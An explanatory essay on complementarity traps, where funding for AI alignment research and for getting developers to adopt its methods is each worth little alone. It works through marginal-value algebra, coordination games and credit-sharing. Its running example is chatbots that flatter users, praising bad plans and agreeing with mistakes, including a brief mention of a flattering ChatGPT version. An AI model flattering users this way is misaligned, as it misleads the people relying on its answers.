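# Complementarity traps in dividing effort between alignment research and its adoption

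## Research, adoption and why each may need the other

Alignment research produces methods, tests and knowledge for making AI systems behave as intended. In its broad sense, it includes safety evaluations and safeguards, such as filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous answers. Adoption effort tries to get developers, platforms or governments to use a safety method and act on its results. Funders and researchers have to divide limited money and time between the two, usually by asking what a little more of each would achieve today. That question can mislead them when each activity is worth little without the other.

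Suppose a university group builds a test that reliably identifies chatbots that flatter users by praising bad business plans and agreeing with their mistakes. The group publishes the test, but no company considers the score when deciding whether to release a model, so chatbots go on flattering people as before. Suppose instead that a company sets up a release committee with the power to hold back a flattering model, but nobody has built a test for flattery. The committee has no results to consider, so it approves the release.

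When neither the test nor the committee exists, a donor might ask what each would achieve alone. Neither would achieve anything, because no one would consult the test and the committee would have no test to consult. The donor therefore gives to something else, although paying for both would have kept flattering models off the market.

The example is starker than life. A real committee could ask staff who had tried the model, and a published test might embarrass a company into acting, so the true values are more likely small than zero. (OpenAI's trouble with a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, a later case, is messier still.)

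### Who does the work

Research and adoption are separate kinds of work more than separate groups of people. Safety researchers at developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI invent methods, and they or their colleagues then have to persuade product managers to adopt them. Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research design tests, run them on companies' models, and may also explain to a company why its score matters. Academics mostly do research, while campaigners press companies and legislators to act. Governments can fund research, run tests themselves, as the UK's AI Security Institute does, or require companies to use a method.

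Philanthropic funders can pay for either research or adoption, and one funder is much larger than the rest. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of grantmakers, estimates that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave about $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025, more than two thirds of what all the listed funders gave. It lists an expected $1 billion for 2026. These figures are best guesses from public information, and some money is counted twice because one funder gave it to another, but the concentration is clear. It matters for the problem of the test and the committee because someone choosing a job has to take the current state of adoption more or less as given when judging whether to do research, while a funder with hundreds of millions of dollars can pay for both.

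### Reasoning at the margin

Marginal value is the extra benefit from one more unit of an activity while everything else stays at its present level. *EA Concept*, an introduction to the idea for the effective altruism movement, explains it with water and diamonds. Water has a very high average value because it keeps people alive, but people in rich countries already have plenty, so one more gallon is worth almost nothing to them. Diamonds have a much lower average value, but one more is still worth a lot because they are scarce.

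Funders think this way because a donation can only fund what a charity does next. *Room for more funding*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that where returns diminish, a donor who judges future donations by a charity's past average will expect too much from them. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, therefore looks at whether an organisation can still put extra money to good use.

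The same reasoning leads to the neglectedness rule, a rule of thumb that effort does more good where fewer resources are already going. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* states it as "All else equal, we prefer causes that receive less attention from others", and gives the example of cancer, which causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but attracts about 100 times as much research funding. The foundation has also found that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far, but it will still enter a crowded field that is important enough.

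The usual reason for the rule is diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, argues in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* that people take the best opportunities first, so each further addition of money or staff achieves less. For example, mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pursue it hard, so it is less likely to be a top opportunity for a new donor. The organisation thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so each doubling of resources produces about the same amount of progress. If one of two otherwise similar problems has a tenth of the money, an extra dollar there does about ten times as much good. The organisation's popular guide, *Want to do good?*, compares this to picking the low-hanging fruit first. The United States already has more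 than 850,000 doctors, so one more adds little, while in poor countries it is possible to save a life for about $5,000.

80,000 Hours attaches conditions to the rule. Returns can increase for a while, more often inside a single organisation than across a whole problem. Neglect is a good sign only if others have bad reasons for staying away. A large group that coordinates its choices should work out the best overall spread of its people and move towards that, instead of having each member look for the single best option at the margin. Critics go further, but even a group that followed this last condition would at least consider the test and the committee together.

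All this concerns whole problems, such as malaria or factory farming. Research and adoption are two parts of the work on one problem, so the rule can guide a choice between them only if it also works for parts of a problem. 80,000 Hours recommends the same questions for comparing projects within an area, and *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues for counting the resources behind each solution separately. But the more narrowly the work is divided, the more likely its parts are to depend on one another. A flattery test protects no one until somebody looks at the result, whereas malaria nets protect people whether or not anyone campaigns against factory farming.

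### Complements, substitutes and the trap

Two activities are complements if more of one raises the marginal value of the other. Batteries, for example, are worth much more to someone who has a torch. Two activities are substitutes if more of one lowers the marginal value of the other, as an umbrella is worth less to someone who already owns a good raincoat. Complementarity is symmetric, as Milgrom and Roberts point out in *Complementarities and Systems* (1994). If having a committee makes a test more valuable, then having the test makes the committee more valuable.

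Coefficient Giving describes a public health case in which research and adoption seem to have needed each other, though it uses the case to show that lead poisoning is preventable. A 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh. The local authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%. Without the first study, the authorities would have had less idea where to look, and if they had ignored it, the lead would presumably have stayed in the turmeric.

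Alignment research can sometimes substitute for adoption effort instead of complementing it. Many safety methods carry an alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance of building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. If researchers cut a method's tax almost to nothing, developers might adopt it without persuasion, and a campaign for it would add little. The case for funding research and adoption together would then mostly disappear.

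When research and adoption are strong complements, a complementarity trap can arise, in which expanding either one alone is not worthwhile given the level of the other, but expanding both together would be. "Complementarity trap" is a descriptive label, not an established term, and Milgrom and Roberts describe the same situation without naming it. Companies outside Japan had often tried to copy single features of Japanese business practice and gained little, while some that adopted many features more or less at once did well. Milgrom and Roberts's explanation is that each change can be a loss by itself even when the whole set is profitable. A manager who tries small changes one at a time will find that none helps, and may conclude that the firm is already doing as well as it can.

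Escaping the trap can also make things worse at first. Milgrom and Roberts note that performance may be much worse halfway through a reform than before it began, which tempts reformers to give up. This could happen at an AI company that has started testing its models for flattery but has not decided how to respond to a bad score. The company spends money on testing and time arguing about the results, but still releases models that flatter users.

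They also warn in their essay that treating each choice as having only two settings, here a test or no test and a committee or no committee, is often convenient but can leave out an alternative that would overturn the analysis. For example, a cheap change in training might reduce flattery without a committee.

### When several parties are stuck

A single funder can fall into the trap by evaluating two grants separately. But different groups often handle research and adoption, and then the trap may also be a coordination failure, a stable outcome in which no one gains by changing course alone, even though another stable outcome would be better for everyone. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, used this idea to explain how an economy can get stuck at a low level of activity. Each producer would work harder if the others did, but none has a reason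 to do so alone.

Cooper and John also show that complementarity is necessary for multiple outcomes of this kind in their model but does not guarantee them. At some point, each party must also raise its own effort at least one-for-one when all the others raise theirs. If the response is always weaker than that, there is only one stable outcome, so the parties cannot be missing a better one. Showing that tests and committees make each other more useful is therefore not enough to establish a trap, since many pairs of activities reinforce each other without creating one.

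*Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026), an economics paper on platforms for AI agents, describes a closely related problem called a "coordination trap". One platform can pay a fixed cost to allow exports, and another can pay a fixed cost to recognise them. If neither gets any return unless the other also invests, each can rationally wait, even when some level of export and recognition would leave both better off after costs. The paper also shows that portability and verification can be complements or substitutes for the exporting platform, depending on the conditions, which is another reason to check the relation in each case.

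The remedy depends on who controls research and adoption. A funder who controls both budgets only has to evaluate them jointly. Separate parties need a way to coordinate, and help for only one of them may be wasted. *Complementary Bias* models discrimination in hiring, with workers and firms each deciding whether to invest based on what they believe about the other side's investment, and finds that policies aimed at only one side are futile. For a similar reason, research grants to academics could fail if companies have no plans to use the results, and so could a law requiring companies to test for something no one can yet measure.

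### Four stages of use

Saying that a company "uses" a safety test can mean very different things, so it helps to separate four stages a method can reach.

A method is published when outsiders can read about it or download it. The university group's flattery test is published once the paper and code are online. A method is run inside a company when the developer's own staff apply it to their models, though only the team that ran it may see the scores. It is consulted in decisions when the people who decide on a release see the result and weigh it against other factors. They may read that a model flatters users heavily and release it anyway. Finally, a method is able to stop a release when a bad result is enough to halt or delay the model. Such a test is called a blocking evaluation.

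Methods do not always pass through the stages in order. A company may build a test for itself and never publish it. Some methods, such as training techniques and labels on AI-made images, are not tests and have no pass or fail result. For these, the nearest thing to the last stage is a rule that the product does not ship without them. It is also hard to tell from outside whether a test can block a release. A test may have that power for years while every model passes, so a lack of blocked releases proves little. A written rule that executives can waive on release day gives a test less power than it appears to.

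Each step has different obstacles. A published test may need weeks of engineering before it works on a company's systems, and someone inside the company has to want it there. Getting the score to decision-makers is more a matter of procedure. Letting the score block a release requires someone senior to give up discretion and accept that a launch may slip, possibly while a competitor's does not. More papers will not help much with that last step, and a funder who groups all these steps together as "adoption" could easily pay for the wrong one.

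### What the cases have to settle

A method can fail to reach the later stages for reasons other than too little effort on its adoption, so that failure alone does not show a trap. A test may measure the wrong thing, or something cheaper may already do its job. Managers may also understand the result and still release the model because delay would cost them money. Further explanation is then unlikely to change their decision, though a legal requirement might.

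Finding out why a method went unused requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. If more adoption effort would have been worthwhile with the method exactly as it was, adoption was merely neglected, and a funder reasoning at the margin could have spotted the opportunity. If a better or cheaper method would have spread without any extra push, the shortage was in research. The situation was a complementarity trap only if neither change would have been worth making alone but both together would have been. It is also possible that even both together would not have been worthwhile, and that people left the method unused for good reason.

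## When marginal value misleads and when it does not

A little algebra can distinguish a complementarity trap from an ordinary bottleneck. Let R be the amount of research, A the amount of adoption effort, and V(R, A) the value they produce together. Both R and A are in units of equal cost, such as a year of one person's work.

If V is smooth, research and adoption are complements when its cross-derivative is positive:

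∂²V/∂R∂A > 0

The derivative of V with respect to R is the marginal value of research. If the derivative of that marginal value with respect to A is positive, additional research becomes more valuable as adoption grows.

Derivatives need amounts that vary smoothly, and a company can't have three tenths of a release committee. Milgrom and Roberts therefore use a more general condition, called supermodularity. For any two options x and y,

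f(x) − f(x ∧ y) ≤ f(x ∨ y) − f(y)

where f is the value of an option, x ∧ y combines the smaller amount of each activity in x and y, and x ∨ y combines the larger amounts. Suppose x is a flattery test with no committee and y is a committee with no test. Then x ∧ y is neither and x ∨ y is both. The left side is what the test adds when there is no committee, and the right side is what it adds when there is one. The condition holds if the test adds at least as much in the second case.

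The "at least" makes this a weak requirement. Two unrelated activities satisfy it, because each adds the same amount however much of the other is done. For smooth functions, the requirement is equivalent to the cross-derivative never being negative.

Milgrom and Roberts show that, under supermodularity, the gain from expanding several activities together is at least as large as the sum of the gains from expanding each alone. The joint gain can be positive even when every separate gain is zero or negative. This is a complementarity trap if the gains are net of costs, including what the same money could have earned elsewhere.

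### A bottleneck that marginal values reveal

The simplest complementary function is V = R × A. The marginal value of research is A, the marginal value of adoption is R, and the cross-derivative is 1 everywhere.

The appendix to *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* considers tasks that pass through several AI agents and count as complete only if every agent succeeds. The expected value of a task is its full value multiplied by each agent's probability of success. Multiplying probabilities is also a reasonable starting point for a flattery test, because the test protects users only if it detects flattery and the company then acts on the result. If the company has a 50% chance of acting, raising the test's chance of working by ten percentage points adds five percentage points to the chance that users are protected. If the company has a 10% chance of acting, the same improvement adds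 one point.

This calculation assumes the two successes are independent. They may not be, because companies are probably more willing to act on a test that works. The appendix shows that the agents remain complements without independence as long as their joint chance of success is supermodular. A bigger limitation is that probabilities can't exceed one, so R × A can only describe the early part of the curve, where the chance of success rises roughly in proportion to effort.

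Suppose there are 8 units of research and 2 of adoption, so V is 16. One more unit of research would raise V by 2, and one more unit of adoption would raise it by 8. A funder with a fixed budget who compares these gains will move money from research to adoption. Moving one unit gives 7 × 3 = 21, moving a second gives 6 × 4 = 24, and moving a third gives 5 × 5 = 25, the highest V that ten units can produce. The two marginal values are then equal, so the funder stops.

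Here the funder finds both the bottleneck and the best allocation by marginal reasoning, even though research and adoption are complements throughout. Complementarity helps, because there is so much research to adopt that another unit of adoption looks very valuable. The neglectedness rule leads to the same choice.

The rule still works if the neglected side is at zero. With 8 units of research and no adoption, V is zero and more research would add nothing, but the first unit of adoption is worth 8. Good tests that no company uses are therefore weak evidence of a trap. If the tests are as good as they look, someone should simply pay for adoption.

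### Starting from nothing

Marginal value misleads when both activities start at zero. The first unit of research adds nothing because there is no adoption, and the first unit of adoption adds nothing because there is no research. Suppose a funder has 10 units to spend and some other cause reliably produces 2 per unit. A funder who compares options one unit at a time gives all 10 to the other cause, which produces 20. Five units of research and five of adoption would have produced 5 × 5 = 25.

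Spending a little on the pair doesn't help either. The best way to spend x units on research and adoption is to split them evenly, which produces (x/2)², or x²/4. The same units would have produced 2x in the other cause. The pair is therefore the better choice only if

x²/4 > 2x, that is, x > 8

The funder has to commit more than 8 of the 10 units before the pair is worth funding at all.

| Units spent on the pair | Value from the pair | Value from the other cause | Total |
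|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

A donor with only 6 units who has to act alone would be right to choose the other cause, but the donor with 10 was wrong to choose it, because 10 units could have funded enough of both research and adoption. If the other cause yields c per unit, committing to the pair is worthwhile only above 4c units, so a donor with better opportunities elsewhere needs to commit more.

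The trap weakens quickly as other people supply research and adoption. If there is already one unit of each, the next unit of either is worth 1, still less than it would be worth in the other cause, but the smallest worthwhile commitment drops from 8 units to 4. At two units of each, the next unit of either is worth 2, the same as the alternative, and the threshold disappears. Above that level, a funder who looks only at marginal values will start funding the pair. "Near zero" therefore means below two units of each in this example, and in general it means low enough that the next unit of either activity is worth less than the best alternative.

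The zeros in the example matter a good deal, because AI safety has had some research and some adoption for years. Anyone who claims that it is trapped has to show that, for a particular method, both are still low enough to create a trap, or that something else is blocking progress.

### Kinks, and how quickly returns diminish

A trap can also arise far from zero if research and adoption have to come in fixed proportions. Let V = min(R, A), the smaller of the two amounts. Suppose each unit of research adapts a test to one company's models, and each unit of adoption persuades one company to use the adapted version. At (5, 5), V is 5. A sixth adapted test would have no company to use it, and a sixth willing company would have no test it could run, so one more unit of either alone adds 0, while one more of each adds 1.

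The function has a kink wherever R equals A. It has no cross-derivative there, but it passes the supermodular test, since another unit of research adds nothing at the old level of adoption and 1 at the higher level. Away from the kink, marginal values work well. At (8, 5) they show that adoption is scarce, and a funder following them will pay for three more units of adoption. At (8, 8) they show that neither is worth expanding, and the funder stops. Following marginal values therefore removes the bottleneck but leaves the funder at the kink, the only place where they fail.

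This trap is much easier to leave than the one at zero, because the funder needs no large commitment and only has to think of buying both research and adoption. One unit of research and one of adoption are enough to produce a gain of 1, so the grant is worthwhile if the alternative yields less than half a unit of value per unit of money.

The difference is how value grows when both activities expand. With R × A, joint returns are increasing. Doubling both research and adoption quadruples the value, so small joint grants do badly and large ones do well. With min(R, A), doubling both only doubles the value. The same is true if value is the square root of R × A. Research and adoption are then still complements, and the first unit of either alone is still worthless. But any sum divided evenly between them produces half a unit of value per unit spent, so a donor could discover this return with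 a very small pair of grants.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model in which the user can choose how strongly the two activities depend on each other. It covers efforts to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, turn out well. A single funder divides money between research and "influence", which means control over how AGI is developed, whether through personal connections or through policy. Influence is broader than adoption effort, but it plays the same part. The two combine into a level of preparedness:

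S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here I is influence, γ is the relative importance of research, and ρ sets how easily research and influence can replace each other. When ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes and preparedness is a weighted average of the two. As ρ falls, a shortage of one becomes harder to make up with the other, and in the limit preparedness equals the minimum of the two.

The advice depends heavily on ρ. If research and influence are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, which is cheaper under Cook and Corlouer's assumptions. If they are very poor substitutes, the funder should spend fast to build up influence, which starts out scarcer. With Cook and Corlouer's standard inputs, research and influence each get roughly half the money.

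They also assume that the probability of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The first bend produces increasing returns, and in the model a poorer funder sometimes does best by saving until it can reach the steep part. Even so, the reported results for the standard inputs suggest that small budgets do not face a trap, because each additional dollar adds less to the probability of success than the one before. The discounted probability of success is about 9% for a funder with a tenth of the assumed $4 billion, 32% with the full sum, and 67% with ten times as much.

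Part of the reason is probably that Cook and Corlouer assume steeply diminishing returns within each activity. Doubling a year's spending on research produces only about 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling spending on influence produces about 1.15 times as much. If value were the product of the two, doubling both budgets would multiply it by only about 1.41. Diminishing returns within each activity can therefore outweigh a real complementarity between them. The funder also starts with stocks of both from earlier spending.

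The model's inputs, around 40 in all, are guesses, and Cook reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Still, the calculation shows that someone who believes in a trap has to argue both that research and adoption depend on each other and that returns to each diminish slowly enough for joint spending to be worthwhile at scale.

### Why piecemeal change fails

The same arithmetic explains failed piecemeal reforms. Suppose a flattery test and a release committee each cost a company 3. Neither prevents any harm alone, but together they prevent harm worth 10. Adding just one loses 3, while adding both gains 4.

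Milgrom and Roberts describe the starting point as a local maximum, where no small change improves the outcome but a larger one would make it clearly better. Their theory allows several such points. The parts fit together at each of them, but some are much more productive than others.

The table above also shows the dip that, as Milgrom and Roberts warn, tempts reformers to give up halfway. The total falls from 20 to 16 as the first four units go to the pair. The next unit spent on the pair adds as much as it would if spent on the alternative, and every unit after that adds more. A funder who reviews the programme after four units should compare the result with what the plan predicted for that point, which is a value of 4 from the pair. If the pair had produced only 1, that would be a good reason to stop.

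Evidence from ordinary firms supports this account, though unevenly. *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Porter and Siggelkow, 2008) reviews studies of management practices. Groups of complementary personnel practices raised productivity a lot on American steel finishing lines, while changes to single practices had little or no effect. A survey of 383 European firms found that firms benefited from changing their structures, processes and boundaries together, but that changing only two of the three had no effect or a negative one.

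Other studies in the same review found no such pattern. One found no evidence of complementarity between new information technology and the skills of call-takers at American emergency call centres. Another used two decades of US census data and found very few complementarities among work practices. It did find that job rotation and self-managed teams complemented each other, but each lowered productivity by itself, and the combined effect was close to zero.

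The flattery test example gives that last result if the test and the committee each cost 3 but together prevent harm worth only 5. Either one alone then loses 3, and the two together lose 1. They are still complements, since each is worth more when the other is in place, but a company that has neither is right to adopt neither.

Porter and Siggelkow add that the relation between two activities can depend on a third. A clothing chain gains more from daily deliveries if its shops also order daily, but only if its tills track what has sold. Similarly, an AI company might need engineers who can retrain a model before either a flattery test or a committee does much good. A funder who paid for the test and the committee would then achieve little if the company lacked those engineers. Two activities may also be complements at some levels and not at others, and research can become a substitute for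 adoption effort once a method is cheap enough to spread unaided.

### Two funders who want the same thing

So far one person has controlled the whole budget. Now suppose two funders hold 5 units each. One can pay directly only for research and the other only for adoption, but either can give to the other cause at 2 units of budget per unit of effort. They care equally about the total and do not mind who produces it.

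If both join the research and adoption project, the total is 5 × 5 = 25. If only one joins, that funder's money achieves nothing, while the other's 5 units produce 10 elsewhere. If neither joins, the total is 20.

| | Second funder joins | Second funder stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First funder joins | 25 | 10 |
| First funder stays out | 10 | 20 |

Two of these outcomes are stable. The total is 25 when both have joined and 20 when both have stayed out, and in either case it would fall to 10 if only one of them switched. Both staying out is a coordination failure because the total would be higher if both joined.

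Whether each funder should join depends on the probability p that the other will. Joining gives an expected total of 25p + 10(1 − p), and staying out gives 10p + 20(1 − p). Joining gives the higher total when 25p > 10, which means p must be above 0.4. Two funders who each put the other's chance of joining at 30% will both stay out, and each will see the other's absence as confirmation of that low estimate.

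The funders' interests don't conflict in this game, so they should be able to coordinate by talking to each other. They could sign pledges that bind only if both sign, which removes the risk of joining alone. Real funders may find this harder because they disagree about how valuable the project is, or because one doubts that the other will keep paying for several years.

Experiments with a related game show that people often coordinate but still fall short. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) had more than 600 people play in random pairs over several rounds. In each round, both players first decided whether to pay for an improvement in the pair's "team skill", which lasted for the rest of the match. They then chose between a team task and an individual task. The team task paid according to the pair's skill, but only if both chose it. Anyone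 who chose it alone earned less than the individual task's safe payment.

Most pairs settled on the team task, but they invested too little, and only 43% of matches reached full efficiency. One cause was that players tended to neglect the benefit of their investment to their partner. This does not apply to the two funders, since each counts the whole total. The other cause was the risk that the partner would choose the safe task even after a player had invested, and the funders face a similar risk. Gill and colleagues also found evidence that investing can signal an intention to choose the team task. A funder who commits publicly to research might similarly raise the other's estimate of p above 0.4, but would risk being left alone with a loss.

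A third party could instead pay the funders to join. *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) analyses such subsidies and shows that the right amount can make the efficient outcome the only stable one. Too large a subsidy brings people into a joint project even when they would all do better to stay out. For example, a government that paid generously for both safety tests and committees to read the results could end up with plenty of testing and review, all based on a test that measures nothing useful.

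Even funders who have agreed to join can get the amounts wrong. Milgrom and Roberts show that with complements, making the same mistake is better on average than making different ones. Suppose each of two funders aims for 5 units but ends up at 4 or 6 with equal chance, and V = min(R, A). If they always err together, V is 4 or 6 and averages 5. If they err independently, V is 6 only when both overshoot, and the average falls to 4.5. Separate research and adoption programmes can therefore lose value just by growing and shrinking at different times.

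### Research that finishes after demand has changed

Marginal value today can also mislead because research takes time. A flattery test started this year may be ready in two years, and its value will depend on how many companies are willing to use it then. The current level of adoption matters only because it helps predict that number.

For example, a group might need 5 units of money and two years to build a test that no company wants now. There is a probability p that in two years a law will require companies to act on such tests. If the law comes, a finished test will be worth 5 a year for the next five years, until a new kind of AI model makes it obsolete. The same money would produce a value of 10 in the other cause.

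A funder who uses today's level of adoption will value the test at zero, whatever p is. But starting now has an expected value of 25p, which is more than 10 if p is above 0.4.

But the funder can also wait. If the law comes, the group can begin work then, finish two years late and get three years of use, worth 15. If it doesn't come, the money goes to the other cause, where it is worth 10. If the delay doesn't harm the other cause, waiting is worth 15p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 5p. Starting now is better only if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.6, starting now gives 15, waiting gives 13 and dropping the test gives 10. At p = 0.45, waiting is the best of the three.

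Slow research strengthens the case for starting early. If the test took four years to build and the law were four years away, a group that waited would finish with one useful year left, worth 5, which is less than the other cause would yield. Waiting would then have no advantage, and the threshold would go back to 0.4. A group hardly needs to forecast demand for work it can finish in a month.

Gill and colleagues' game illustrates the point more simply. An improvement in team skill raises earnings in every remaining round, so it is worth less the later it comes. If it costs 6 and adds 1 per round to each player's earnings, the pair as a whole recovers the cost only when at least three rounds remain. With fewer rounds left, the improvement is not worth making even if cooperation is certain.

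Today's adoption can also mislead in the other direction. A company that is eager to use a test now may have lost interest, or its lead in AI, by the time the test is ready. Cook and Corlouer guess that half of any influence over AI developers disappears in about 2.8 years, while research loses only about 3% of its value a year. If so, less than half of today's influence will remain at the end of a three-year project unless someone keeps renewing it. This is a reason to do slow research first and build influence when the results are nearly ready. But they also guess that competition is making influence more expensive, with a dollar in 2022 buying about 60% of what it bought in 2015, which is a reason to start building influence early. Research may also lose value faster than they guess, because the systems that researchers study have changed so quickly since 2022.

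### The cost of misjudging complements

Funders seldom know how strongly research and adoption interact, so it matters which mistakes about the interaction do the most harm. *Misperceiving Interactions Among Complements and Substitutes* (Siggelkow, 2002) uses a mathematical model of an organisation choosing among activities that affect one another. The decision-makers may misjudge the strength of the interaction, sometimes because the organisation's accounting or incentives lead them to overlook it. In the model, mistakes about complements do more harm than mistakes about substitutes.

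A small example, separate from Siggelkow's own model, shows how this can happen. Let

V = 6R + 6A − ½R² − ½A² + kRA

where k is the strength of the interaction, positive for complements and negative for substitutes. A planner who wrongly believes that k is zero will choose 6 units of each activity. If k is really 0.5, the best choice is 12 of each, worth 72, and the planner gets 54. If k is really −0.5, the best choice is 4 of each, worth 24, and the planner gets 18. Overlooking the complementarity costs 18, and overlooking an equally strong substitution costs 6.

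In both cases the planner loses a quarter of the possible gain. The loss is three times as large with complements because the possible gain is three times as large. Each activity makes the other worth expanding, so the best plan is further from the one that ignores the interaction.

The planner in this example is mistaken but not trapped. At (6, 6), with k at 0.5, a small addition to either activity is still worth 3 per unit. If the planner measured marginal values again after carrying out the first plan, it would find that both activities should get more, and repeated adjustments would lead to 12 of each. In a trap, the planner would find no reason to change the mistaken plan, however often it measured again.

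Siggelkow concludes that organisations should spend more on learning about interactions between complements than between substitutes. The model also implies that paying divisions for their own results makes more sense when their products are substitutes. For a funder whose separate research and policy teams complement each other, this is an argument against judging each team only on its own grants. Siggelkow also finds that as interactions strengthen, systems of complements become more fragile, while systems of substitutes can become more stable.

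Advice to look for interactions is incomplete because people can also imagine ones that do not exist. In *Consequences of Misspecified Mental Models*, Martignoni, Menon and Siggelkow (2016) simulated managers who made each kind of error. Missing a real interaction and inventing a false one had opposite effects on how much the managers explored and therefore on how well they did. These effects reversed depending on whether one manager controlled all the choices. The same mistaken belief may therefore help a funder who controls both the research and adoption budgets but hurt one who controls only one of them.

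### Checking for a trap

The examples suggest four questions to ask before concluding that research and adoption are stuck.

1. Would one more unit of research, and separately one more unit of adoption, each do less good than the best alternative? This can happen when both are near zero, or at a kink where they have to grow in step. If one is plentiful and the other scarce, the scarce one is usually worth funding by itself.

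2. Would expanding both together do better than the alternative after all costs, and how large would the expansion have to be? When joint returns increase with scale, a small trial may fail although a large programme would succeed. When they don't, a modest pair of grants should be enough to find out.

3. Who decides? If there are separate funders, each needs a reason to expect that the others will join, and conditional pledges are often the cheapest way to provide it.

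4. How long will each part take? The levels that matter are those likely to exist when the work is finished, and for slow research they may look nothing like today's.

The answers to the first two questions determine whether there is a trap. Separate funders and long delays can make a trap harder to notice or escape, but they can't create one where a single extra grant for research or adoption would already be worth making.

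## The dispute over marginal reasoning in charity evaluation

Donors to anti-poverty charities often have years of records on costs and results, so they can estimate what the next dollar will achieve from what the last one achieved. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, call this "myopic marginalism". An evaluator divides a programme's total benefits by its total cost or, with better records, the latest increase in benefits by the latest increase in cost. The evaluator predicts that the next dollar will do about as well, as long as the charity has room for more funding. This works for malaria nets, because handing out one more net is much like handing out the one before, but Côté and Steuwer argue that it fails when benefits come in large steps instead of rising steadily with spending.

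In their example, a farmer named Mnemosyne wants to clear a heavy rock from her land. One person can't lift it but two just can, so she calls her wife, Scathach, and they move it together. If each is credited with what changed when she joined, Mnemosyne added nothing and Scathach added one moved rock, although they did the same work. Mnemosyne has many more rocks and considers hiring labourers. If she assumes each worker will add only what the first person did, she will expect nothing from any number of workers and leave the rocks where they are. She should instead compare what teams of different sizes could do and hire the one that gives the best value.

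Mnemosyne can make two mistakes. If one worker is already in the field, adding a second gets the rock moved, and she misses this only because she judges the second worker's value by the first's. If nobody is in the field, one worker alone achieves nothing, so even a perfect estimate of marginal value wouldn't help her, and she has to consider hiring two.

Côté and Steuwer's main case is charities that try to end a harmful social norm. In communities that practise infibulation, the most severe form of female genital mutilation, men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, and women have no prospects outside marriage. Everyone would be better off if the practice stopped, but a family that stops alone damages its daughter's chances of marrying. As more families stop, this penalty shrinks and eventually disappears, and the remaining families quickly stop too. Footbinding in China lasted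 a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up.

If it takes n families to reach that point, a charity that has persuaded n − 1 of them has only made those families worse off. The whole benefit comes from persuading the nth. An evaluator who assesses the charity just before then will find that its spending has produced no benefit.

A bad score counts against a programme only if a good programme would probably have scored better. On past returns, a campaign one family short of success scores zero, the same as one that will never succeed. This is a fair criticism of judging charities by past returns, and a reply to a sceptic who says that a charity without proven results deserves no support. But Côté and Steuwer accept that many well-meant programmes achieve little, and the criticism gives a donor no reason to think that any particular campaign is close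 to success.

### Lumps and complements

Lumpiness describes how benefits respond to the total amount of effort, while complementarity describes how two kinds of effort affect each other. Either can occur without the other. A water treatment plant, another of Côté and Steuwer's examples, cleans no water until its builders have covered the fixed costs. It needs only more money, and planners usually know roughly what those costs are, so an evaluator can include them in the calculation. The function V = R × A has no jumps, but research is worth nothing without adoption.

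Near a threshold the two are harder to tell apart. If research and adoption were interchangeable, so that only their sum mattered, value would be V = f(R + A). For a smooth f, the cross-derivative is then

∂²V/∂R∂A = f″(R + A)

which is positive where returns increase and negative where they diminish. On the rising part of the curve, a unit of research makes a unit of adoption more valuable simply by bringing the total closer to the steep part. Further along, the same two activities are substitutes. Mnemosyne's workers follow this pattern, since a second worker makes the first useful and a third makes any one of them dispensable.

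The distinction affects what a funder should pay for. If only the total of research and adoption matters, more of either will help to reach the threshold, but if their product (R × A) matters, the funder needs both.

For the social norm, complementarity creates the lump. Each family that refuses makes it easier for the next to refuse, so there is a tipping point, and the charity's donors see a long stretch without results followed by a sudden change. The same could happen among AI companies if each found it easier to hold back a flattering model once its competitors did so.

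### Dividing the credit

Joint results also make it easy to count the same benefit twice. Suppose a flattery test and a release committee together produce a benefit worth 25, and either alone produces nothing. Removing either one would lose the whole 25, so if the research team and the adoption team each report the difference they made, their claims add up to 50.

The Shapley value avoids this by averaging each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could have joined. Whichever of research and adoption comes first adds 0, and the other then adds 25. Each therefore averages 12.5 over the two orders, and the shares add up to the total of 25.

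Double-counting can lead backers to keep funding a poor project. Suppose each team costs 5 units of money, and each unit of money would produce 3 units of good elsewhere. Each team's backer reasons that withdrawing would give up 25 units of good to gain 15, which is true as long as the other backer stays. But the two teams together cost 10 units of money, which would have produced 30 units of good elsewhere. Each team's Shapley share of 12.5 is below 15, which correctly indicates that the money would do more good elsewhere.

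Côté and Steuwer think that the Shapley value could in principle handle lumpy benefits, but that donors can seldom compute it because the calculation needs the output of every possible group of contributors, including groups that never formed. Mnemosyne knew from the start that a rock takes two people, but a charity fighting a social norm doesn't know the equivalent number, n, and may not know how many stable outcomes there are. Earlier campaigns are an unreliable guide because attitudes vary from place to place, and campaigns against some norms have no precedent. Only China ever practised footbinding, so reformers there could not have learned n from another country.

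A donor who knows what every combination would produce has little use for the Shapley value, because they can simply pick the best combination. The shares can also lead to the wrong choice once some of the money has been spent. If the research team has already built its test, and the 5 units for adoption would produce 15 elsewhere, then funding adoption is better because it brings in the full 25, but a donor who credited adoption with only 12.5 would turn it down. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit afterwards, or for checking that separate claims don't exceed the total.

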